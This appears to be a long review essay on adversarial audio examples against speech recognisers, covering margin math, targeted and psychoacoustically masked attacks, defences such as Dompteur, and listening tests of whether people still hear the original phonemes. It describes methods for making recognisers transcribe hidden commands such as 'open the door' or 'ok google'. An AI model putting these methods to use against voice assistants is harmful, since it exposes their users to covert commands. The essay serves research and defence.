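The margin is positive when the recogniser is right, zero on the decision boundary and negative when the rival scores higher. If the scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, a margin of 8 means that the recogniser gives "beach" about 3,000 times the probability of "peach".

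The gradient of the margin, g, lists how quickly the margin changes with each number in the recording. For a small perturbation v,

m(x + v) ≈ m(x) + g · v

Here g · v means multiplying each number in g by the matching number in v and adding up the results. The sum equals |g| × |v| × cos θ, where |g| and |v| are the lengths of g and v, treated as arrows in space, and θ is the angle between them. A perturbation of a given length therefore lowers the margin most when it points directly against g. In that case it lowers the margin by |g| × |v|, so the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length

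|v| = m(x) / |g|

A recogniser is easy to fool if its margin is small or its gradient is steep.

The formula is exact only when the boundary is flat. *DeepFool* (2015), a paper on fooling neural networks, handles curved boundaries by taking the step, recalculating the gradient and repeating until the output changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation very slightly, because two outputs are tied for a recording exactly on the boundary.

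In the opening example, the margin is 25 − VOT − 5y. The gradient is −1 for VOT and −5 for y, so its length is √26, or about 5.1, and the boundary is 25/5.1 = 4.9 units away. The shortest step across it adds about 1 ms of VOT and 4.8 to y. A listener whose boundary is at 25 ms still hears as clear a /b/ as before. The exact mixture depends on the units, since nobody can say how much y is equivalent to a millisecond of VOT. This problem does not arise with real recordings, because the attacker changes sample values that all have the same unit.

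### Thousands of tiny changes

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses recordings in a common format, with 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Suppose a one-second recording of "beach" has a margin of 8 and samples typically about 1,000 in size. Suppose also that changing any one sample by 1 raises the margin by 0.00005 if the change is in one direction and lowers it by the same amount if the change is in the other.

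Changing one sample by 10 then moves the margin by only 0.0005. But if the attacker changes all 16,000 samples by 10, each in the direction that lowers the margin, the effects add up to 16,000 × 0.0005 = 8, and the recording reaches the boundary. Each change is only 1% of a typical sample, so the perturbation has a ten-thousandth of the speech's power, or 40 dB less.

In the same example, the perturbation has little to do with VOT. Suppose that adding 25 ms of VOT would also take the recording to the boundary. This would change only about 400 samples, but each by roughly 1,000, because it replaces voicing with a puff of air. That change has length 1,000 × √400 = 20,000, while the shortest perturbation has length 10 × √16,000, or about 1,265.

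Both routes end at the same boundary, the shorter one at a right angle and the longer one at a slant. If the boundary is flat, the cosine of the angle between the routes is the shorter length divided by the longer one, here 1,265/20,000 = 0.063. The angle is therefore about 86 degrees, nearly perpendicular. The perturbation moves the sound only 0.4% (0.063²) of the way to the real "peach", which corresponds to 0.1 ms of VOT.

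No real boundary stays flat over such a long distance, and VOT is not the only cue to /p/. But even if the attacker ignored the recogniser and aimed straight for the real "peach", a perturbation of this size would cover only 6.3% of the distance, or about 1.6 ms of VOT, because a very quiet perturbation doesn't have enough energy to reproduce a large phonetic change.

Recent speech networks have boundaries this close to ordinary recordings. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) attacked a large version of Wav2Vec2 that sorts clips by the word spoken. Perturbations with at most a thousandth of the speech's energy (30 dB below it) cut its accuracy from 95.2% to 5.5%. Two other widely used networks, HuBERT and WavLM, did about as badly.

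### From one word to a whole sentence

A sentence has far too many possible transcripts for an attacker to compare them one by one. Attackers instead use the transcription loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser gives to one chosen transcript. If the target phrase t has a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and if it has a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.1. Carlini and Wagner look for a perturbation that keeps the total of two terms as small as possible:

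|v|² + c × loss(x + v, t)

The first term penalises large perturbations, and the second penalises recordings that the recogniser is unlikely to transcribe as t. The constant c sets how much extra noise the attacker will accept to make t more probable. In an untargeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the correct transcript and tries to increase it.

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, which gives a probability for each letter 50 times a second. They chose 10 wrong phrases at random for each of 100 recordings, and every time they found a perturbation that made DeepSpeech transcribe the recording as the chosen phrase. On average, the perturbation's loudest sample was 31 dB below the recording's, or about 1/35 as large.

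Some of the noise added to reduce the transcription loss is unnecessary. If the target is "peach" and the recogniser already outputs "beach", the attacker only needs to change the first letter, but the loss also falls when the other four become more certain. Carlini and Wagner therefore tried a margin-based loss, which compares each target letter's score with that of the highest-scoring alternative and ignores the letter once its score is higher. This reduced the average perturbation from −31 to −38 dB, though the new recordings worked reliably only when the recogniser used its simplest method of choosing letters.

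In a further test, a single step along the gradient could make DeepSpeech output something wrong, but it could not produce a chosen phrase, because the loss fell at first and then levelled off. The flat-boundary formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the nearest wrong answer but a poor one to a distant target such as "delete all data".

### Just past the boundary or far beyond it

If an attacker stops when the margin is −0.1, the recogniser gives "peach" 52% and "beach" 48%, so the recording is ambiguous to it. Continuing until the margin is −8 removes that ambiguity, because "peach" then gets 3,000 times the probability of "beach". If the boundary is flat and the margin started at 8, this second perturbation has twice the amplitude of the smallest one that works, so it is 6 dB louder.

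Carlini and Wagner found that, with their smallest perturbations, a little random noise made DeepSpeech stop transcribing the target phrase, even when the noise was too faint to affect its transcripts of ordinary speech. To keep the target phrase in the transcript despite such noise, they had to push the recording further past the boundary with a perturbation about 10 dB louder. To keep it there after MP3 compression, the perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder.

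This fragility offers a way to compare recognisers with listeners, whose answers to a borderline syllable vary from trial to trial. If an experimenter added new, faint noise on each pass, the recogniser should transcribe a recording just past the boundary sometimes as "beach" and sometimes as "peach". It should transcribe a recording far past the boundary as "peach" every time.

Sometimes the boundary is between transcribing another word and stopping, and no phoneme boundary corresponds to it. Whisper ends its transcript with a special marker, and *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) discusses attacks that make this marker appear too early. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that one such attack gave a small version of Whisper a word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken) of 99.5%. Carlini and Wagner also found silence an easy target, and could erase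 any phrase with a perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech.

### The masking threshold

The term |v|² measures energy, which poorly predicts what people hear. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, note that people may hear a perturbation with small sample values but miss one with large values if the speech covers it. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Lp clipping*, explain that clipping every sample to a fixed limit distorts the waveform and can create unpleasant new frequencies.

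The alternative is to use the masking threshold, the level below which one sound is inaudible because another is present. A loud tone hides quieter tones at nearby frequencies. To find the threshold for a recording, software divides it into short overlapping windows, finds the strong peaks in each window's spectrum and estimates how much each peak hides at frequencies on either side. It then combines these estimates with the quietest level that people can hear in silence. The threshold is high around a strong formant and low during a pause.

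*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* adds a penalty to the transcription loss for any part of the perturbation above this threshold. At each frequency, the penalty is

max(level of the perturbation − masking threshold, 0)

with both levels in decibels, and the attack uses the average over all frequencies. If the threshold is 45 dB, a perturbation at 40 dB costs nothing and one at 50 dB costs 5. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* first finds a small perturbation that fools the recogniser, then removes the limit on its size and reduces only the audible part. The final perturbation can therefore have more energy than the first one and still be harder to hear.

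If an attack fully met this constraint and the threshold were right for the listener, the listener would hear no change, so the perturbation could not shift their phoneme boundary. In practice, the constraint is a penalty that the attack balances against fooling the recogniser, and the threshold comes from a general model of hearing. Listening tests are therefore still necessary. So far, researchers testing masked perturbations have mostly asked listeners about noise or audible differences, and none have tested them at a phoneme boundary.

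### Do some phonemes give way more easily?

If perturbations worked by exaggerating phonetic cues, some phonemes should be easier to change than others. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) report that some are. They took one recording from each of 109 English speakers and tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe it as each of 16 target phrases. They conclude that fricatives, affricates (a stop that runs into a fricative, like the "ch" of "chase") and contrasts between voiced and unvoiced stops are the least stable, and that phrases rich in vowels are more stable.

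However, they mainly measured voices. They used two speaker-recognition systems to test whether each altered recording still matched the original speaker, and the table gives the share of speakers for whom it did.

| Target phrase | Syllables | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| "do go big bag dig" | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| "shhh she sees the sea fish" | 6 | 99% | 100% |
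| "call emergency services" | 8 | 97% | 98% |
| "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 11 | 91% | 98% |
| A 19-word sentence about a wizard | 27 | 44% | 72% |

The fricative-heavy phrase and the phrase full of voiced stops both had almost perfect match rates. The match rate mostly falls as phrases get longer, and the longest phrases also had louder perturbations. A finer measure of how well the first system separated speakers was somewhat lower for the fricative phrase than for the stop phrase (7.5 against 8.4), which slightly supports the claim about fricatives. But the two phrases also differ in other ways, including length.

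The phrases are also what the attackers wanted DeepSpeech to output, not what the speakers said, so a target full of /s/ sounds doesn't show what happened to any /s/ in the recording. Dar and colleagues mention consonants replacing one another and vowels shifting towards the middle of the mouth, but they don't count how often each phoneme turned into another, and they didn't test human listeners.

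Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues studied phonemes more directly in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*. Their attack splits a stretch of speech into components, discards the faintest ones and rebuilds the recording from the rest. In one experiment, they discarded half the components of a single phoneme in each sentence and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The altered phonemes lasted 31 ms on average.

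Changing one phoneme could ruin the whole transcript. When a phoneme in "temper" was altered, a Google recogniser transcribed "The emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple". Facebook's Wit turned "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" into "nope". Abdullah and colleagues roughly estimate, from the average similarity between the old and new transcripts, that after one altered phoneme Wit gets seven of the next ten words wrong and the Google system gets two wrong.

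Errors can spread like this because recognisers use surrounding text and sound to choose each word. In the "temper" example, even the words before the altered phoneme came out wrong. Many wrong words are therefore poor evidence that the attacker changed many speech sounds. An experimenter comparing a recogniser with a listener has to look at one phoneme and the competing phoneme, because a word error rate also counts the errors in neighbouring words.

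In this study, vowels were the easiest phonemes to attack, the reverse of what Dar and colleagues report. This held only when the researchers split the sound into frequencies. When they derived the components from the recording itself, all phonemes were about equally vulnerable. Many recognisers also begin by splitting sound into frequencies, so the vulnerability of vowels may come from that step and have little to do with how clear vowels are to people.

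Abdullah and colleagues also ran a listening test, but they altered whole words in it. Sixty-one people listened to a conversation of about a minute over the phone and transcribed it. They correctly transcribed 98% of the unaltered samples and 90% of the altered ones. Most mistakes were omitted sentences from the beginning of the recording rather than misheard words.

The researchers report no significant difference because the p-value of 0.024 missed the strict limit of 0.01 they had set in advance. That is not evidence that the change had no effect. The altered samples may have been slightly harder to understand, and a larger test could have settled the question. The researchers did not test how people heard the single altered phonemes.

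### Patterns people ignore or exaggerated phonetic cues

Abdullah and colleagues believe that recognisers have learned to depend on faint sounds in speech that people ignore. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea with Kaldi, a hybrid recogniser. They filtered out everything below the masking threshold, so people should have heard no difference, and Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.9% to 8.7%.

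Kaldi may have made mistakes because it had been using the inaudible sound, or only because it had not been trained on filtered speech. The researchers then trained a new version on filtered speech. Its error rate was 6.1% with filtered speech and 6.3% with ordinary speech, so a recogniser can do nearly as well without the inaudible parts.

If attacks worked mainly through inaudible sound, this filter should have forced attackers to use much louder perturbations. Eisenhofer and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and tried to make the recogniser transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". They also tested stricter filters, which removed even audible sounds up to 14 dB above the masking threshold.

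| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Average SNR of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, perturbation hidden by masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filter at the masking threshold | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filter 6 dB above it | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filter 12 dB above it | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filter 14 dB above it | 0 of 50 | – |

Removing only the inaudible sound made perturbations about 5 dB louder and didn't stop a single attack. Eisenhofer and colleagues emphasise a 24 dB increase, which comes from the filter set at 12 dB, where only two attacks succeeded. Kaldi's use of inaudible sound therefore made attacks easier to hide, but they worked mainly because Kaldi was also vulnerable to changes in sound that people can hear.

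Sound can be audible without being a cue to any phoneme. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* comes closest to testing whether attacks alter phonetic cues. Its attack slightly changes a neural network's summary of the speech, which carries information about phonemes, and turns the result back into sound. This raised the word error rate of the small version of Whisper from 4.8% to 75.4%. The same recordings raised the error rate to 53% for a large version of Whisper and to about 40% for HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, although the attack had not used any of those systems.

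Ten volunteers who transcribed the recordings made errors on only 5.5% of the words, which suggests that the attack leaves most phonemes recognisable to people, even though it works on a phonetic summary. It may affect several recognisers because they rely on the same patterns, which people don't use. But the volunteers heard whole sentences, and context could have helped them recover a consonant that had moved part of the way towards another.

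Many human mishearings depend on precise timing. In Cooke's experiments, moving a word by 20 ms relative to the noise was sometimes enough to change what people heard. Xie and colleagues built a system that attacks speech before it is spoken. It uses the first few seconds of a sentence and a language model to predict the next words, then generates three seconds of perturbation to play over them. Played 20 dB below the speech, the perturbation raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate from 2.1% to 35.6%. The system can't predict exactly when each consonant will arrive, so the perturbation probably doesn't depend on precise timing the way those human mishearings do.

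There is some evidence that adversarial perturbations exaggerate phonetic cues. Carlini and Wagner note that the best targeted attack before theirs could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original. Abdullah and colleagues noticed that the wrong transcripts sometimes sounded like the right ones, and that the resemblance weakened as distortion increased. These observations suggest that it takes less distortion to cross a boundary between similar-sounding words, as expected if recognisers use some of the same cues as people. But the easiest way to cross such a boundary may still be a change that means nothing to a listener.

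The margin calculation suggests that both explanations can be partly right. The shortest perturbation changes every feature that affects the recogniser's scores, but it mostly changes those that shift the scores a lot for little energy. Phonetic cues take a lot of energy to change, since a real change from /b/ to /p/ alters hundreds of samples by large amounts. As long as the scores also depend on features that take less energy to change, the perturbation will contain only a trace of the phonetic cue.

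Training can make a recogniser harder to fool with small changes to the sound. Mousavi and colleagues trained Wav2Vec2 so that such changes had less effect inside the network, then moved its decision boundaries further from ordinary recordings. Accuracy under attack rose from 5.5% to 67.4%, while accuracy on unaltered speech fell from 95.2% to 92.3%. For about two-thirds of the clips, none of their attacks at 30 dB below the speech changed the network's answer. Most of the original weakness therefore came from how the network processed the sound, since the altered recordings still contained enough information for a better-trained network to recognise the words.

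Perturbations that fool such a network should contain more of the phonetic change. In the earlier example, the shortest perturbation was 40 dB below the speech and contained a VOT change of 0.1 ms. If a more robust recogniser had its VOT boundary in the same place but the shortest perturbation that fooled it was 30 dB below the speech, the same formula would give 1 ms. At 20 dB below, it would give 10 ms, enough to move a syllable with a VOT of 20 ms across an English listener's boundary. Making the perturbation louder against an ordinary recogniser would not change VOT as much, because most of the extra energy would still go into the features that change its output with little energy.

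## What listeners hear in perturbed speech

If an adversarial perturbation mostly changes features that people don't use to identify phonemes, listeners should keep hearing the original words, even when they notice something wrong with the recording. This is mostly what happens in listening tests. But these tests are much better evidence about whether people notice a perturbation than about whether it makes a consonant less clear.

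### Eighteen people and one-second commands

Vadillo and Santana tested whether people could still recognise perturbed words and whether they noticed the perturbation. They used one-second recordings of words such as "yes", "down" and "stop", and a small recogniser that sorts clips into ten commands, other words and silence. Their perturbations were universal, meaning the attacker computes one noise and adds it to any recording of a given command. The best perturbations changed the recogniser's answer for more than 70% of recordings in seven of the 12 classes.

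Vadillo and Santana first tried perturbations computed for individual recordings and considered them "undoubtedly imperceptible", so they ran the listening test on universal perturbations. Because universal perturbations have to be louder than those made for a single recording, the results don't apply to every attack.

Eighteen people each listened to 12 clips, some clean and some perturbed, named the command in each and rated how natural it sounded. They mislabelled 13 of the 216 clips: 9 of the 110 clean ones and 4 of the 106 perturbed ones. People could evidently still recognise the perturbed commands. The lower error rate for perturbed clips doesn't mean that the perturbation helped, because the two groups contained different words. For example, "down" made up 22 of the clean clips but only two of the perturbed ones. In an earlier experiment with the same collection of recordings, people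 recognised 93.5% of clean commands and 92.0% of perturbed ones.

Listeners often noticed the noise in perturbed clips. When rating naturalness from 1 (clearly an artificial noise) to 5 (clearly no artificial noise), they gave a 4 or 5 to 65.5% of the clean clips and 33% of the perturbed ones. The gap was widest for quiet recordings, where 86.9% of perturbed clips got a 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of clean ones. For loud recordings, perturbed clips got high ratings at least as often as clean ones.

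Each person then did six ABX trials, in which A and B were the clean and perturbed versions of a recording:

| Recordings | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% (35 of 36) | 85–99% |
| Medium | 91.7% (33 of 36) | 78–98% |
| Loud | 55.6% (20 of 36) | 38–72% |

The loudness of the recording matters because Vadillo and Santana limited the perturbations to the same fixed size for every recording. A loud voice masks more of the same noise than a quiet one.

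Thirty-six trials are too few to support Vadillo and Santana's conclusion that people cannot distinguish the loud recordings from their perturbed versions. The true accuracy could be as high as 72%, which a listener would score by hearing the difference on 44% of trials and guessing on the rest. The results for quiet and medium recordings are much better supported, since even the lower ends of their intervals are far above 50%.

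### Why a perturbation at −32 dB can be easy to hear

Most of these perturbations met the limit that researchers commonly treat as acceptable, which is −32 dB. The usual measure compares the largest sample in the perturbation v with the largest sample in the recording x:

level of v = 20 log₁₀(max |v|) − 20 log₁₀(max |x|)

Every 20 dB corresponds to a factor of ten, so at −32 dB the perturbation's largest sample is about 1/40 the size of the recording's. In ten of the 12 classes, more than 90% of recordings met this limit. The exceptions were "up", with 89%, and silence, with 48%.

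The measure is misleading because it compares only the loudest moment of the perturbation with the loudest moment of the speech. Suppose a one-second clip contains the word "stop", with samples that peak at 10,000, and the rest is faint room noise with samples of about 20. A steady perturbation with a peak of 200 has a level of −34 dB, so it passes. But if its typical sample is 80, it is four times the size of the room noise, and a listener may well hear a hiss before and after the word.

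Vadillo and Santana measured perturbations separately in the speech and the background, counting as speech the stretch that contains 95% of the clip's energy. They compared average sizes as well as peaks. During the speech, nearly all the perturbations were below −32 dB by either measure. In the background, most were above −32 dB by the average measure, and about half were above −20 dB, which means they were more than a tenth the size of the sound around them.

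The old and new measures can rank perturbations differently. Vadillo and Santana's demonstration page has one clip at −30 dB on the old measure and another at −35 dB, so the second should be harder to hear. On the new measure the order reverses, with the first at −13 dB and the second at −8 dB.

The SNR has the opposite sign, so a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. It compares average power over the whole recording, so it doesn't depend on a single peak, but it still barely reflects the pauses. Suppose half of a recording is speech with 1,000 times the perturbation's power, and the other half is a pause with a tenth of the perturbation's power. The SNR is 30 dB in the speech and −10 dB in the pause, but 27 dB overall.

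Eisenhofer and colleagues used a segmental SNR for their attacks on the recogniser Kaldi. This is the average of the SNRs of successive 16 ms segments. In the same example, the segmental SNR would be 10 dB, because the pause counts as much as the speech. The same perturbation can therefore have an SNR of 27 dB in one paper and 10 dB in another.

Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), the same two researchers under their full surnames, later published a version of the study with 36 listeners and again concluded that the conventional measures do not reliably indicate what people hear. In *How to fool audio models for AI*, a University of the Basque Country article about this work, Vadillo says that the problem "remains open" and that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

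### Perturbations that the speech should mask

Some attackers use a model of hearing to keep the perturbation below the masking threshold, the level under which the speech should make it inaudible. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* reports a listening test of this method. The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed simple check questions. Each person did 20 trials of one of three tasks: saying whether a recording had any background noise, choosing the original from a pair, or saying whether two recordings were identical. They wore headphones and could replay the sounds.

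The table compares an unmasked attack, which uses Carlini and Wagner's method, with two masked ones. The researchers designed one masked attack to go straight into the recogniser as a file, and the other to keep working despite room echoes.

| Listeners' answers | Unmasked, fed in directly | Masked, fed in directly | Masked, for simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in the perturbed recording | 66% | 23% | 83% |
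| Heard noise in the clean recording | 19% | 19% | 6% |
| Chose the original from a pair | 82% | 66% | 89% |
| Said that the pair differed | 76% | 24% | 71% |

When people heard one recording at a time, the masked attack fed in directly was nearly as inconspicuous as clean speech (23% versus 19%, a difference that was not statistically significant). It was easier to notice when people heard recordings in pairs. They chose the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and 24% said that the two recordings differed, compared with 15% when both were the same recording. The masking threshold evidently hid most of the perturbation, but some people could still hear part of it.

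The attack for simulated rooms was easy to hear despite the masking, so the paper's title is accurate only if "imperceptible" and "robust" refer to separate attacks. The researchers tested robustness only in simulation, without playing the recordings through a loudspeaker, and this attack worked about half the time.

Such figures may not be comparable between experiments, because a listener's answer to "Is there any noise?" depends partly on what else they have heard. The share of people who heard noise in the clean recordings fell from 19% to 6% when the other recordings in the session were obviously noisy. The researchers suggest that the contrast made clean speech easier to recognise as clean.

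The researchers did not ask anyone to write down the words, so the experiment measured whether listeners could detect the perturbation but not whether they still heard the same words. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues measured both in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. In their 2019 experiment, 22 non-native English speakers transcribed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Each person heard nine original recordings and nine perturbed ones, each of which made Kaldi output a hidden message. The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the perturbed recordings.

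This is better evidence for label preservation than near-perfect scores would be, because the listeners made enough mistakes with clean speech to leave room for an increase. But many of those mistakes probably came from the difficult vocabulary, and a slightly less distinct consonant might not have added to them.

Each listener also heard three perturbations without the speech, and nobody recognised any words in them. The hidden message was therefore not a faint voice covered by the original speech.

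Schönherr and colleagues measured sound quality with a standard test called MUSHRA, in which listeners compare several versions of a recording with the original and rate each from 0 to 100. One version is an unlabelled copy of the original, and another, the anchor, is deliberately poor. Researchers can exclude listeners who fail to recognise the copy or the anchor. The 27 remaining listeners usually rated the originals above the masked attacks, and the masked attacks above the unmasked ones. So people could hear that a recording had changed, although another group transcribed such recordings as accurately as clean ones.

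Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, found a similar pattern with 25 colleagues and friends:

| | Original | Unmasked attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average SNR | – | 22.7 dB | 7.1 dB |
| Listeners called it clean | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Listeners called it identical to the original | 90% | 0% | 44% |
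| Listeners chose the original from the pair | – | 80% | 80% |

The masked perturbation had about 37 times as much power relative to the speech as the other one, yet more than twice as many listeners called the recording clean. An attacker who judged the perturbations by SNR alone would have chosen the more noticeable one. The masked perturbation was still perceptible, since people who knew that one recording in a pair was the original chose correctly 80% of the time.

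Ettenhofer and colleagues also report that people transcribed every version correctly. Each participant transcribed only one recording, in one of five versions, so this result rests on about five answers per version. One person who heard the unmasked attack picked out "please" from the hidden phrase "please open the door". Nobody identified any hidden words in the masked attack.

### Messages hidden in music

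*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* used music instead of speech, perturbing a Bach cello suite and a song by Owl City. The perturbations made a recogniser transcribe "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google", even when a loudspeaker or radio played the music. Label preservation can't be tested on the Bach recording because it is instrumental and contains no phonemes. The Owl City clip includes singing, but the researchers did not ask whether the lyrics still sounded the same.

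Twenty-five people listened to each of the six perturbed clips. Depending on the clip, 32% to 56% heard something abnormal, and some compared the sound to a bad phone call or birds in the background. Without answers for the unaltered music, it is hard to know how many of these reports the perturbation caused. In the speech experiment above, 19% of people heard noise in clean recordings.

No listener heard the hidden phrase. The researchers then told listeners that the clip contained one of eight phrases and asked them to choose. Across the six clips, 46 of the 150 answers named a phrase, and six of those 46 (13%) were right, which is about the rate expected from random guessing.

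An earlier study that the paper describes did ask listeners about the lyrics of perturbed songs. Only 2.2% thought the words had changed, while about 65% noticed abnormal noises. Even in that study, a listener would probably have overlooked a small change to one consonant.

### Removing the sound that people cannot hear

Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained Kaldi on speech with the inaudible parts removed to make attacks easier to notice. The modified system, Dompteur, filters out any sound below the masking threshold plus a chosen margin, and everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz.

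An attack that tried to stay below the masking threshold never succeeded against Dompteur, a speech recogniser that filters out sound people can't hear, because the filter removed the perturbation. Attackers who accounted for the filter could still succeed by using audible sound. So when perturbations against an ordinary recogniser lie largely in sound that people don't hear, it is because the attacker chose to put them there.

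To check that people noticed the attacks on Dompteur, Eisenhofer and colleagues ran an online MUSHRA test with 355 people. The test used six sets of sounds, two each based on speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the original, an anchor, a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB. For speech, the version heard explained about 82% of the variation in ratings. The researchers conclude that attacks on Dompteur are clearly noticeable.

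The 82% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it includes the original and an anchor that the researchers deliberately made noisier than all the attacks. The figure would have been large even if the four attacks had sounded alike. The conclusion is easier to accept for the attacks with a 12 dB margin, in which the noise was more powerful than the speech.

A further experiment suggests that attacks can succeed without adding noise at frequencies that don't matter for phonemes. Eisenhofer and colleagues turned off the masking filter and restricted the recogniser to narrower ranges of frequency. Attacks succeeded on 18 of 20 recordings with a range of 300 to 7,000 Hz, at an average SNR of 7.8 dB, and on 12 of 20 with a range of 500 to 3,000 Hz, at 7.4 dB. The narrower range includes the region around the second formant, where extra noise pushed people's answers towards /aba/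 or /ada/ in the experiments by Varnet and colleagues.

A successful perturbation can therefore fit within the frequencies that carry important phonetic cues. It may not change those cues, however, since noise can be in the right frequency range but at the wrong moment. The MUSHRA test doesn't show whether the cues changed, because listeners rated only sound quality. Eisenhofer and colleagues would ideally like attacks to require so much change that a person hears the attacker's phrase too, but they leave that to future work.

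### Resynthesised speech

Some newer attacks synthesise new speech instead of adding noise to the recording. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AudioShield, a system meant to protect private conversations from automatic transcription. A neural network converts the speech into a compact code, adds a fixed change to the code, and synthesises new speech from the result. Four commercial recognisers got at least half of the characters wrong in 78% to 91% of clips.

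Forty-nine people rated the sound quality of perturbed speech clips from 1 to 5. AudioShield averaged 2.91, only about the middle of the scale, compared with 1.16 to 1.56 for three older methods that add noise directly. A program that predicts quality ratings scored AudioShield's clips at 2.45 and clean speech at 3.99. In a smaller test over the video-call service Zoom, 36 people gave AudioShield an average of 3.61.

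A quality rating is particularly weak evidence here that listeners still hear the original words. The network resynthesises all of the speech, so it can alter a consonant's formants and timing in ways that added hiss does not. Jin and colleagues also trained the change to resemble the code for a voice saying a target phrase, such as "open the door". If the system turned "beach" into a clear "peach", a listener who didn't know the original word could still give it the top quality rating.

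The content ratings in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) and the transcription test in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) give more direct evidence about the words. They can detect a word that has become hard to recognise, but they don't show how close its consonants are to a phoneme boundary.

### Why clear words are a weak test

The words in these experiments were mostly clear to begin with, so a small shift towards another phoneme would hardly affect listeners' answers. In the earlier example, increasing the voice onset time of a clear "beach" from 0 to 10 ms added only about one "peach" answer per hundred plays. An increase from 20 to 30 ms would have added about 64.

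The choice of words can also hide a shift. Vadillo and Santana's commands included "down" but not "town". Someone who heard a consonant partway between /d/ and /t/ would very likely answer "down", because they weren't expecting "town". In whole sentences, the surrounding words can have the same effect.

Detection tests such as ABX don't show whether a perturbation moved a speech sound towards another phoneme. A listener can get every trial right by listening for hiss in the silence after the word, even if the consonant sounds exactly as before. Another listener might get the same score by noticing that the consonant had changed.

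The experiments also lacked a matched-noise control. In the telephone test by Abdullah and colleagues, people made noticeably more mistakes with the altered speech. But the researchers did not include speech with the same amount of sound removed at random, so we cannot know whether the mistakes had anything to do with what fooled the recogniser.

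## Forced-choice tests of what people perceive in adversarial inputs

Someone who can't say what words a recording contains may still have heard some of them. This matters for garbled voice commands that speech recognisers can decode but people reportedly hear as noise. The researchers who developed these commands paid people online to transcribe them. They judged that only one of 377 transcripts had the right meaning, compared with 74% of transcripts of ordinary spoken commands.

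People heard a little more than this figure suggests, since about a quarter of the transcripts shared at least one word with the command. In another test, the researchers put a garbled phrase between two ordinary ones, and only 24% of people tried to transcribe it. The researchers concluded that most people thought it wasn't speech. But a listener who heard a voice and couldn't make out the words might also not have tried to transcribe it.

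### Why people perceive more than they report

In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone argue that free transcription is a poor test of what people perceive. People have to decide how sure they need to be before writing a word down, and which parts of a vague impression are worth reporting. Forced choice removes most of these decisions, so even a faint impression can affect the answer.

A simple model shows how much the task can matter. Suppose each clip gives the listener an impression of how speech-like it is, and this impression varies randomly from one hearing to the next. Let d′ be the average difference in impression between garbled commands and non-speech, measured in standard deviations of that random variation. A listener who hears one of each and picks the more speech-like clip will be right with probability

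P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If d′ is 0.77, the listener will be right 71% of the time. But suppose the same listener hears the clips one at a time and calls a clip speech only if it seems at least three standard deviations more speech-like than the average non-speech clip. They will do so for about 1.3% of the garbled commands and 0.1% of the non-speech clips. An experimenter would probably conclude that the listener heard no speech, although the listener's impressions are the same in both tasks.

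Any single correct answer in a forced-choice test may be luck, so the results are only meaningful when averaged over many trials. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which tests people on perturbed images, adds a "Cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses. The button helps show when people knowingly recognise something, but people with only a faint impression may press it instead of guessing. The test can then miss faint impressions, as transcription does. The listening test with perturbed music had this weakness too, since most answers named no phrase.

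### Five experiments with garbled commands

Lepori and Firestone made new garbled commands with the original researchers' software. The software targets the recogniser CMU Sphinx and makes each phoneme as short as possible, so a phoneme may last only a third as long as usual.

Each experiment had 100 participants, recruited online. The analysis excluded participants who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers, though the results remained statistically significant with everyone included.

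| Task | People analysed | Correct answers (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips is speech | 56 | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 83 | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a phrase | 70 | 67.6% |
| Choose the last word, with the options hidden until the clip ends | 77 | 67.8% |
| Solve a spoken sum | 80 | 64.6% |

In the two speech-detection tasks, the non-speech clips were the same commands played backwards. A reversed clip has the same length, loudness and frequencies as the original, so people could not use these to find the speech. But reversing a clip changes its rhythm and the way each sound starts and fades. People could therefore have succeeded without identifying any words, and Lepori and Firestone accept that rhythm or a phoneme or two might have been enough.

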